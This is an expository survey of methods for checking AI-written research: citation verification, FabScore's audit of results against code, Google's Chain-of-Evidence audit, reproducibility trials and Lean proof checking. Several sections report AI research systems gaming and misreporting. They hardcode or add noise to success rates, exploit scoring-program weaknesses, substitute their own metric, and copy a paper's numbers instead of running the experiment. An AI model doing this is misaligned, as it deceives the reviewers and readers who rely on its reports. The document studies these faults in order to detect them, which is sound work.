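Ordinary screening stops few phantom references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the phantom references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals, 85.3% of the phantom references remained.

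Conferences have responded with penalties. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats phantom references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. ACL, a language processing conference, also rejected submissions over them in 2026, then found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. According to GPTZero, its detection software, which it sells, scans every reference submitted to EMNLP 2026, and senior committee members check the ones it flags. One unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and the authors may lose the right to submit in 2026 and 2027. In January 2026, however, the NeurIPS board seemed unsure what to do about at least 53 accepted papers with phantom references, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

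In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as references that do not exist. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a thread on X, as Tay notes. CERN Courier (2026) reports that after the year, some authors must also submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

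These are versions of the weakest-link rule, since one bad reference can disqualify a whole paper, even if the reference itself is unimportant. Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, argues that unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". There is some evidence for this, since manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had phantom references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted, even though the moderators do not systematically check bibliographies. But Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a phantom reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, and they argue against automatic penalties.

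The rule also depends on people checking the flags. In 2024, Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 1,035 papers, but only 20 contained a confirmed phantom reference. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would have turned away about one paper in seven, almost all of them without good reason.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

Authors can avoid these penalties by looking up their references before submitting. But this doesn't catch real works cited for claims they don't support, a problem that Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

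Support has degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes six cases:

- The cited work is on an unrelated topic.
- It is on a related topic but does not discuss the claim.
- It discusses the claim, but the citing paper misreports a value or interpretation.
- It contradicts the claim.
- It supports part of the claim, or a weaker version.
- It fully supports the claim.

To decide among them, a checker must identify which claim the citation belongs to, find the relevant passages in the cited work, and judge whether they support the claim. Each step can fail. The citing sentence may make several claims, the evidence may be in a table that the search misses, or the checker may have only the abstract.

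In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested only the last step. They gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the cited work. When the models could reason before answering, they correctly told right citations from wrong ones in 95% to 98% of cases. They were much worse at naming the type of error, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.60 averaged over the ten possible labels. Scores were low for claims that went further than the evidence (0.28 to 0.53) and for claims with only partial support (0.19 to 0.43). A model that picks the wrong label may still have caught the error, but its verdict is less useful to an author who has to fix the sentence.

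The figure of 95% to 98% is probably too optimistic for real papers. Annotators created most of the errors by altering correct citations, and in 45% of the wrong citations the passage contained nothing that supported the claim, which was the easiest kind of error to recognize. *RefVerifier* (2026) finds related gaps in other tests, some of which use only abstracts or supply claims that have already been extracted.

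Real errors can be subtler. One study surveyed 220 papers that used focus groups and found that the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. Another paper cited it as recommending three groups, though it had recommended no number. As Liu and colleagues recount, its authors later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had turned its description of what researchers do into advice about what they should do. A judge has to notice the difference between describing and recommending, which a search for matching words or numbers will not reveal.

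Citations by AI agents often fall short in this way. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that three models gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. A model judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%, about a third lower, even though this category is the easiest to define.

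Human authors make many such errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals that estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with about half of the errors being major. The two figures come from different fields and use different standards, so they do not show whether people or models cite more accurately.

### Letting readers follow the evidence

Automatic verdicts on whether a source supports a claim are unreliable, so another approach is to help readers judge for themselves. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2026) presents an interface for AI answers to scientific questions. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the interface splits it into claims and shows how many excerpts from the answer's sources support or contradict each one. The reader can open an excerpt in the original PDF. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see passages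 from that paper, which helps show when a source is only repeating someone else's finding.

Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with the new interface and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. Factual correctness averaged 4.13 with the interface and 3.07 with the chatbot. Participants also recognized more of the evidence afterwards when they had used the interface (51.3% against 17.3%), but the researchers had used the interface to pick the test items, which favored the interface.

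The study was small and covered only two claims. It tested a polished prototype, for which the researchers prepared the material in advance and found some of the papers by hand. They did not measure what happens when the interface wrongly labels an excerpt as supporting a claim. Still, the design involves the reader in the step where models are weakest, and seven participants used it to look specifically for contradicting evidence.

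The interface draws only on works the answer already cites. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that if the answer's sources are one-sided, the display will be too, and suggest adding a search for evidence on all sides.

### What the paper should have cited

A literature search is the main way to check whether a paper cites the right works. A judge turns the paper's claim into a neutral question, looks for studies that answer it, and compares them with the bibliography. The search may turn up an earlier source for an idea, a study closer to the claim, or contrary results. But no database lists the works that a given sentence ought to cite, and experts may disagree about them. If the search finds nothing, the judge may just have used the wrong search terms.

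Models may favor prominent authors when choosing sources. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing unmatched references, the real references favored more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and a famous author's paper may well be the right one to cite. But checking citations one at a time would not detect the pattern.

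An invented case shows how much selection can matter. Suppose that nine trials have tested whether a reminder app helps patients take their blood pressure pills. Three trials, with 100 patients each, found that the share of patients taking their pills rose by 8, 10 and 12 percentage points. The other six, with 400 patients each, found no change on average. An AI-written review contains this paragraph:

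> Reminder apps can help patients take their medication. One trial found an increase of 8 percentage points, a second found 10, and a third found 12.

The review cites the three successful trials. All three exist, their details are correct, and each supports the sentence that cites it. An interface that shows only the cited works would show three supporting studies and no opposing ones. From these, a reader would reasonably expect an improvement of about 10 points, but the average over all 2,700 patients is (300 × 10 + 2,400 × 0) ÷ 2,700, or about 1.1 points.

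## Checking reported results against code and data

Unlike a citation, a new result has no outside source to check it against. The closest substitute is the code and data behind it. A judge can read the code to see whether it does what the paper describes, look for the reported number in the saved output, or rerun the experiment. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses all three methods to check the numerical results of AI-written papers. The paper defines fabrication as any mismatch between a paper and its code or data, intentional or not, so the term covers ordinary bugs as well as invented numbers.

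### How FabScore checks a number

FabScore gives the paper and its code to a coding agent, an AI model that can read files and run commands. The agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, along with every figure. It leaves out settings that the researchers chose, such as the number of training rounds, and statements without numbers, such as "significant improvement".
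2. It reads the paper and the code without running anything. This settles some claims, for instance when a saved log contains the reported value, or when the code uses a different model from the one the paper names.
3. For claims that are still open, it runs the smallest useful part of the code and compares the output with the paper.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
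|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the saved output or a new run supports the claim. |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data the paper describes. |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one the paper describes. |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match the paper, but the number does not. |
| No code files | The agent finds nothing relevant to the claim. |
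| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds something relevant, but not enough to decide. |

The last two verdicts count as "unverifiable". A verdict of fabrication requires code or output that visibly contradicts the paper, so missing code is never enough. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the underlying data or reproduce the figure. A finished image in the project's files isn't sufficient, because it could have come from anywhere.

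### Three kinds of fabrication

A paper submitted to Agents4Science, the conference for papers written mainly by AI, contained fabricated data. It reported that its anomaly detection method improved F1 by 15–30% on real datasets, but the project's files contain no such comparison. A script lists the scores as fixed values, starting with 0.85, and according to a comment in the code, the script creates synthetic data for demonstration.

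Another Agents4Science submission reported a fabricated success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, without counting successful attempts.

In one example of result fabrication, a paper by FARS, an automated research system from 2026, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in the project's results file is 2.2.

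The first two examples show that the categories overlap, since both scripts made up scores. When more than one label fits, FabScore uses the one for the earliest stage of the experiment, so a problem with the data takes priority over a problem with the procedure. Human checkers agreed with the label for 83.8% of the fabrications they confirmed.

Experiment fabrications were the most common, with 1,174 cases, compared with 206 result fabrications and 99 data fabrications. In 44.6% of them, simulated or fixed values replaced part of the experiment. In another 24.0%, the code calculated a measure incorrectly, which could easily be an honest mistake. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the cases by cause.

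### How much FabScore found

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8%, and judged 21.2% to be fabricated. The rates varied enormously between sources:

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024), 30 papers | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
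| MLR-Agent (2025), 30 papers | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, 27 accepted papers | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, 27 rejected papers | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026), 30 papers | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems, while people helped produce the Agents4Science papers. The overall rate of 21.2% depends on how many papers came from each source, so it is not an estimate for AI-written papers in general. FARS had the lowest rate, perhaps because it used newer models and several cooperating agents.

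The accepted Agents4Science papers look much better than the rejected ones partly because FabScore could not check most of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it could settle, about 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones. The difference is still large, though each group has only 27 papers.

Fabricated claims also cluster in particular papers. FabScore found them in only half of MLR-Agent's papers, but they made up half of all the agent's claims, so many of the affected papers probably consisted largely of fabricated numbers. One line of code that invents a success rate can invalidate a whole table, so the number of fabricated claims is a poor measure of how many separate faults a paper has.

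### How much FabScore misses

Six people with experience in AI research checked the fabrications that FabScore detected in 30 papers, with two people examining each one. They confirmed 142 of the 144, a precision of 98.6%. They checked only the detected fabrications, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too long. The share that FabScore misses is therefore unknown and could be more than half.

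The same test suggests that FabScore misses a large share of fabrications. The results above used Claude Code as FabScore's agent. When the agent was OpenAI's Codex, FabScore flagged 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the checkers confirmed 270. If both agents extracted the same claims, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications and Claude Code found at most 53% of them. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because Codex raised more false alarms (its precision was 80.1%), often on claims where the checkers found too little evidence to reach a verdict. The fabrication rates in the table are therefore probably too low.

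*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured missed errors directly, using programming problems from scientific research for which scientists had written numerical tests. An AI auditor that saw each problem and its code, but not the tests, flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Some of the apparent false alarms were reasonable, because the code did differ from the description or the tests were too weak. The auditor's task differed from FabScore's, so these rates do not apply to FabScore, but they show that checking code by reading it can be unreliable.

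### Why reading the paper is not enough

Reviewers who rely on the text do much worse than FabScore. Chen and colleagues report that AI reviewers flagged only 13.8% of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore found in Agents4Science papers. The reviewers caught 51.9% of the data fabrications but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught at least one fabrication, 63.3% did so through a contradiction within the paper and only 4.1% through a mismatch with the code.

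This comparison is somewhat harsh on the reviewers. A fabrication counted as caught only if a reviewer criticized that particular claim. A reviewer who complained that all the results looked simulated, without naming any, would have received no credit.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested more directly whether code and logs help AI auditors detect four kinds of fault in automated research. The auditors did about as well as guessing when they had only the paper, and significantly better on all four faults when they also had the code and logs. This makes sense, because a made-up success rate of 85.5% can look exactly like a real one in a paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

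### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

FabScore checks many numbers in each paper, but not whether an experiment achieved its score by cheating. Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit checks for such cheating. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) announced the audit in July 2026, together with the AI research system that gives the announcement its title. The full paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), uses an earlier name for the system.

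The researchers had five AI systems, including their own, write three papers on each of five computing problems, for a total of 75. One problem was to copy data between cloud servers as cheaply as possible. Every problem came with a program that scored solutions, which made the results unusually easy to check. The audit has four parts:

- Score verification runs the submitted solution again and compares its score with the one in the paper.
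- The check for specification violations looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, such as code that exploits a weakness in the scoring program. Five runs of a language model judge each solution, and the majority decides.
- Reference verification looks for phantom references.
- The method–code check uses a language model to compare the paper's method section with the code. The paper may leave out details, but it fails if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

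| System | Scores confirmed | Rule violations | Phantom references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

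(The score check covers only four of the problems, because scores on the fifth depend on the speed of the computer.)

A paper can report its score fairly accurately and still misdescribe its method. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, which was 3% above the 3,214 average the auditors got when they reran the code. But the paper described a special way of encoding conflicts and a fast method for estimating costs, and the code contained neither. AutoResearchClaw writes its papers in a separate phase, without access to information about how the solution works, which probably explains why it did worst on the check of whether the described method matches the code.

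Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had replaced the official score with its own measure and used it consistently throughout the paper, so a reviewer who read only the paper might have found nothing wrong.

Some failures reflect the test more than the papers. Several AutoResearchClaw solutions crashed because they needed extra files that were missing when the auditors ran them. Meng and colleagues attribute most of AI Scientist v2's rule violations to the system being poorly suited to the tasks. They advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule violations or on whether the method matches the code.

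The audit also missed violations. On a task about arranging tables, solutions from three systems raised their scores by moving values between columns, which the scoring program did not detect. A majority of the five judging runs flagged this in AI-Researcher's solution, but only two flagged it in DeepScientist's and one in ScientistOne's. The table therefore shows zero violations for DeepScientist and ScientistOne, although each had at least one. People reviewed every problem flagged by the first three checks, which removed false alarms, but nobody searched systematically for problems the audit had missed.

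Google's announcement also describes its own system, ScientistOne, more favorably than the paper does. In the announcement, Meng and Pfister cite "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of how the other systems exaggerated simple code. According to the paper, that description comes from the one ScientistOne paper whose method did not match its code.

### Linking claims to evidence during writing

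ScientistOne records where each number comes from while it writes a paper, whereas someone auditing a finished paper has to work this out. It first outlines the paper and tags every factual claim with a pointer to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, a saved score or a reference. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the main score is right, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggerations. The system corrects the outline and writes the paper from it. It then checks the claims in the draft against their tagged evidence, and rewrites or removes those that fail.

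ScientistOne's 15 papers contained 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them (98.1%) matched the log line in their tag. Most of the other 12 were mistakes by the checker, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Meng and colleagues found at most four genuine errors. However, the check accepted differences of up to 5%, which is larger than the improvements many machine learning papers claim. For example, a reported accuracy of 90% would match a logged accuracy of 86%.

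*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that writing introduces errors even when the results are correct. AI agents rewrote 51 published papers from the original tables, figures and references, the code if available, and an overview of about 460 words. A language model then split each new version into claims and compared them with the original paper, and a coding agent rechecked the apparent contradictions. The table shows the average number of major contradictions per paper, such as wrong numbers or incorrect descriptions of the method.

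| Agent and model | Major contradictions per paper | Presentation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 |
| Team of Claude Code agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 3.82 |

The version with the best presentation score had more than three times as many major contradictions as the most accurate one, so good presentation is a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers checked 97 of the contradictions by hand and found that 96% were real. As with FabScore, they did not measure how many contradictions the method missed. The method also needs an original paper for comparison, so it can test AI writers but not check a new paper.

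The agents made fewer of these errors when they had more information. In a test on 12 papers, a longer overview of about 1,490 words reduced major contradictions per paper from 9.8 to 2.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 for Sonnet 4. The agents had probably been filling gaps with guesses. Requiring a source for every claim should expose such guesses, and ScientistOne's results are consistent with that. But the systems in Google's study differ in many other ways, so the study does not show how much of ScientistOne's advantage comes from linking claims to evidence.

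Links to evidence also do not replace an outside audit. They show that the paper agrees with the system's records, but the records may be misleading. For example, ScientistOne's inflated score on the table-arranging task could be traced fully to its log. Vague claims like "near-optimal" cannot be checked against a log at all, and Meng and colleagues found that such exaggerations went undetected. ScientistOne also removes the tags from the finished paper, so readers can follow the links only if they receive the records separately.

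### Missing code and the cost of running it

All these checks need the code and data, which are often incomplete. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) tried to audit 188 projects produced by AI research agents but had to exclude 92, including 79 that lacked datasets or trained models. Like FabScore, it treated these projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. This is fair to honest authors, but it also means that withholding data keeps a false claim from being exposed.

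Even when the code is available, it may not produce a useful run. FactReview, the claim-by-claim reviewing system, writes a plan for each claim that needs a run, listing the command, the reported value and anything missing. If the run fails, FactReview may make up to three rounds of repairs to file paths, software versions and similar settings, but it may not change the experiment itself.

A result *o* counts as evidence about a claim *c* only if

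(*d<sub>o</sub>*, *m<sub>o</sub>*, *θ<sub>o</sub>*) = (*d<sub>c</sub>*, *m<sub>c</sub>*, *θ<sub>c</sub>*)

where *d* is the dataset and the part of it used, *m* is the measure and how the code calculates it, and *θ* is the model. This prevents FactReview from treating a successful run of the wrong experiment as confirmation.

In a test of FactReview on 28 papers with code, most of the papers dropped out along the way:

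| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Data, models and software ready | 19 |
| At least one experiment completed | 14 |
| Reported measure obtained | 11 |
| Result usable as evidence for a claim | 8 |

Three rounds of repairs raised the number of runs that gave usable evidence from 24 to 36 of the 56 planned, though the last round added only one.

Running the code changed few verdicts. Without it, the share of sound claims that FactReview recognized in the 28 papers fell from 80.0% to 76.8%, and the share of flawed or questionable claims that it wrongly accepted rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, or about eight more out of 510. Similarly, 85.9% of the result fabrications that FabScore found contradicted saved output, while only 10.2% came to light because a new run gave a different number. However, FabScore ran code only when reading had not settled the claim, so the 10.2% understates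 what running code for every claim could find.

Running code can still provide evidence for a suspicion raised by reading it. FactReview's reading of the code for the paper on 3D city scenes suggested that the user's instructions might not control the textures. FactReview then ran the program with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and both times the program passed the same descriptions to the part that draws the textures.

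FactReview's model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average. For papers with at least one completed experiment, the total was $14.40, of which $10.30 paid for computing. These costs are low partly because the test limited each paper to 60 minutes and one graphics processor. An experiment that takes weeks on many processors would cost far more to repeat.

The reports could also save reviewers time. In a study of 36 papers, participants with a FactReview report found 9.4 known problems per paper in 24.8 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 95.6 minutes when they worked alone. As in the test of claim extraction, the annotators' lists of known problems may have favored FactReview.

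### Results that vary between runs

A new run can give a different number even when the paper is right, because many experiments involve chance. The Chain-of-Evidence audit therefore scores each solution five times and allows a relative difference of

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ ÷ |*s̄*|)

where *s̄* is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the paper's score can differ by 2.4%. This covers variation in scoring a finished solution. Training a model again from a new random starting point often produces larger differences.

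The direction of small differences can also be informative. In 13 of the papers that failed score verification, the paper and the code used the same measure but gave different values. Nine of these differences were under 5%, small enough to be chance, but in all nine the paper's value was better than the new run's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Reporting the best of several runs would produce this pattern.

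FactReview uses the uncertainty that a paper reports or, if the paper reports none, plans repeated runs. For the paper on 3D city scenes, two runs gave image quality scores of 392.46 and 390.18 (lower is better), while the paper reported 368.72. The gap was about ten times the difference between the two runs. FactReview still labelled the claim "questioned" rather than "flawed", because the authors might be able to explain the gap.

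Asking the authors can resolve many such cases. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each table and figure, authors stated which command to run, what output to expect, how much it might vary and what they could not share. An AI agent then checked 133 results from 36 papers, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

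The agent could not reproduce the result in 85 of the checks, but in 68 of these there was no reason to ask the authors for anything. The data might be private, for example, or the full experiment too long to run. Treating every failed run as a fault would therefore have been wrong four times out of five. Three of the 48 successful checks also revealed something that needed explaining or fixing. The reviewers closed all 20 issues they had raised, using the authors' responses and further checks, although some results were never fully reproduced. The approach depends on honest statements from authors, since a generous tolerance can hide a real discrepancy.

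The judges also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues mention that the organizers of a project to reproduce papers from the machine learning conference ICML withdrew an accusation of error after discovering that they had compared running times in different units. They also describe a social science test in which AI agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes copied the numbers from the paper. A checker that did this could report a result as reproduced without running the experiment.

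## Mathematical papers whose every step is checked by machine

Rerunning an experiment can leave doubt even when the paper is right, because results vary and judges make mistakes. A mathematical proof can avoid both problems if it is written in a formal language, because a program can then check each step exactly. Decomposed evaluation of such a proof can be complete, since the program checks every part of the argument, including the inferences that connect the parts. If they all pass, the formal theorem is true.

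### How a proof checker works

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular language of this kind among mathematicians. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions and results that the kernel has already accepted. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls this a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The check does not depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how careful the writer was.

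If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood, the first result is true. The second result uses only the axioms and the first result, so it is also true, and so on up to the final theorem. Human judges can't guarantee this because they sometimes make mistakes, and under the weakest-link rule those mistakes cause many long, sound arguments to fail. A kernel without bugs passes every valid step and no invalid one, so the rule rejects no sound proofs, and longer proofs are as reliable as short ones.

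A kernel also catches the error that Ought's judges missed most often, where the subclaims are true but do not establish the conclusion. In Lean, the step from subclaims to conclusion must also pass the kernel's check. A writer can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", but Lean then marks the proof as incomplete.

Because the kernel checks everything, people can work on one proof without trusting one another. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets out the structure of a proof while strangers fill in the missing steps. Contributors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results. AI models have made formal proofs much easier to write. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify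 their own papers.

All this depends on the kernel being correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug report. An independent kernel had also accepted the false proof, but only in an out-of-date version with an unrelated bug.

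Lean has since added four more kernels that users can run on the same proof, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to. If someone rechecks a proof with these kernels, a false theorem would have to get past several independent programs, so the greater risk is that the theorem is not the one the paper announces.

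### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel establishes that a proof supports the formal statement. It does not process the paper's prose, so it cannot detect that the formal statement means something else. The website of Lean has a small example that is easy to spoil. It defines prime numbers and proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor. The definition has two conditions:

- *n* is greater than 1;
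- no number between 1 and *n* divides *n*.

Suppose the writer forgets the first condition. Then 1 counts as prime, and since 1 divides everything, the theorem has a one-line proof. The theorem is still true under the ordinary definition of prime, but this proof does not show it.

The same slip can make a false claim appear proved. Suppose a paper claims that every number above 1 has an odd prime factor. This is wrong for 2, 4 and 8, whose only prime factor is 2. Under the faulty definition, 1 is an odd prime and divides every number, so Lean accepts the proof. Every inference is valid, and a reader who sees only the word "prime" in the final statement would have no reason to suspect an error.

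Other slips make a statement too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

*a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but a working kernel will reject every attempted proof. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but no evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

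For short statements built from Mathlib's definitions, which human experts have checked, an experienced reader can usually find either kind of mistake. But in one current attempt, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

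The author considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable here, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But the argument fails if the definition is too broad, since a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

Even when the formal statement of a theorem is correct, a machine-checked proof of it does not show that the proof written in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any formal proof of a given theorem from translating the whole paper faithfully, argument by argument. Lean's acceptance shows only that an AI system has done the first, easier task. If the written proof has a gap, the system may prove the theorem another way, and the gap stays in the paper.

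Bastounis and colleagues report that the formal proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. This does not undermine the theorem, which needs only a correct statement and one valid proof, but it matters to readers who study the written argument or want to reuse its methods. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns mathematical writing in general, and a careful reader may still easily compare a particular paper with its formal version.

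### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of these distinctions began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model had been given about 4,000 problems and OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Referees could not read so many papers quickly, so machine checking was the obvious way to find out which were right.

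Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The rest had none, and OpenAI warned in its notes, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a formal version. In any faithful formal version of the argument, a kernel would have rejected the faulty step and everything built on it.

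The three withdrawals alone are weak evidence of how much safer the formalized papers are. All three came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random error would more likely than not have occurred among those. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formalized results. Leech and colleagues also count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level.

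Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found that about 38 (13%) came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. Counting the paper as "checked in Lean" would wrongly imply that the proof of the conjecture had been checked, when only the corollary had been.

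Xena proposes four questions to ask before relying on AI-generated Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Programs can answer the last three questions, although this may take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. According to the Xena post, attempts to compile it ran out of memory until it was run on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Answering the question about the statement still takes a person who knows both Lean and the subject.

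On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, because nobody had done the work. The author had no reason to expect failures.

A much smaller audit suggests that such failures are more likely in the descriptions of proofs than in the proofs themselves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the same four questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, though this does not make their theorems false. But thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The files all come from one website, so they are not a representative sample.

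### What people still had to judge

A committee that examined another of OpenAI's proofs gives the clearest account of what is left for experts to check. OpenAI's model had proved that a pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The company gave the material to five experts before publication. In their statement of November 3, part of a series by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they report that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

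The check turned out to be necessary. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The underlying mathematics was therefore good enough, but showing this took people who knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to satisfy, because a valid proof of the original statement could not have shown it.

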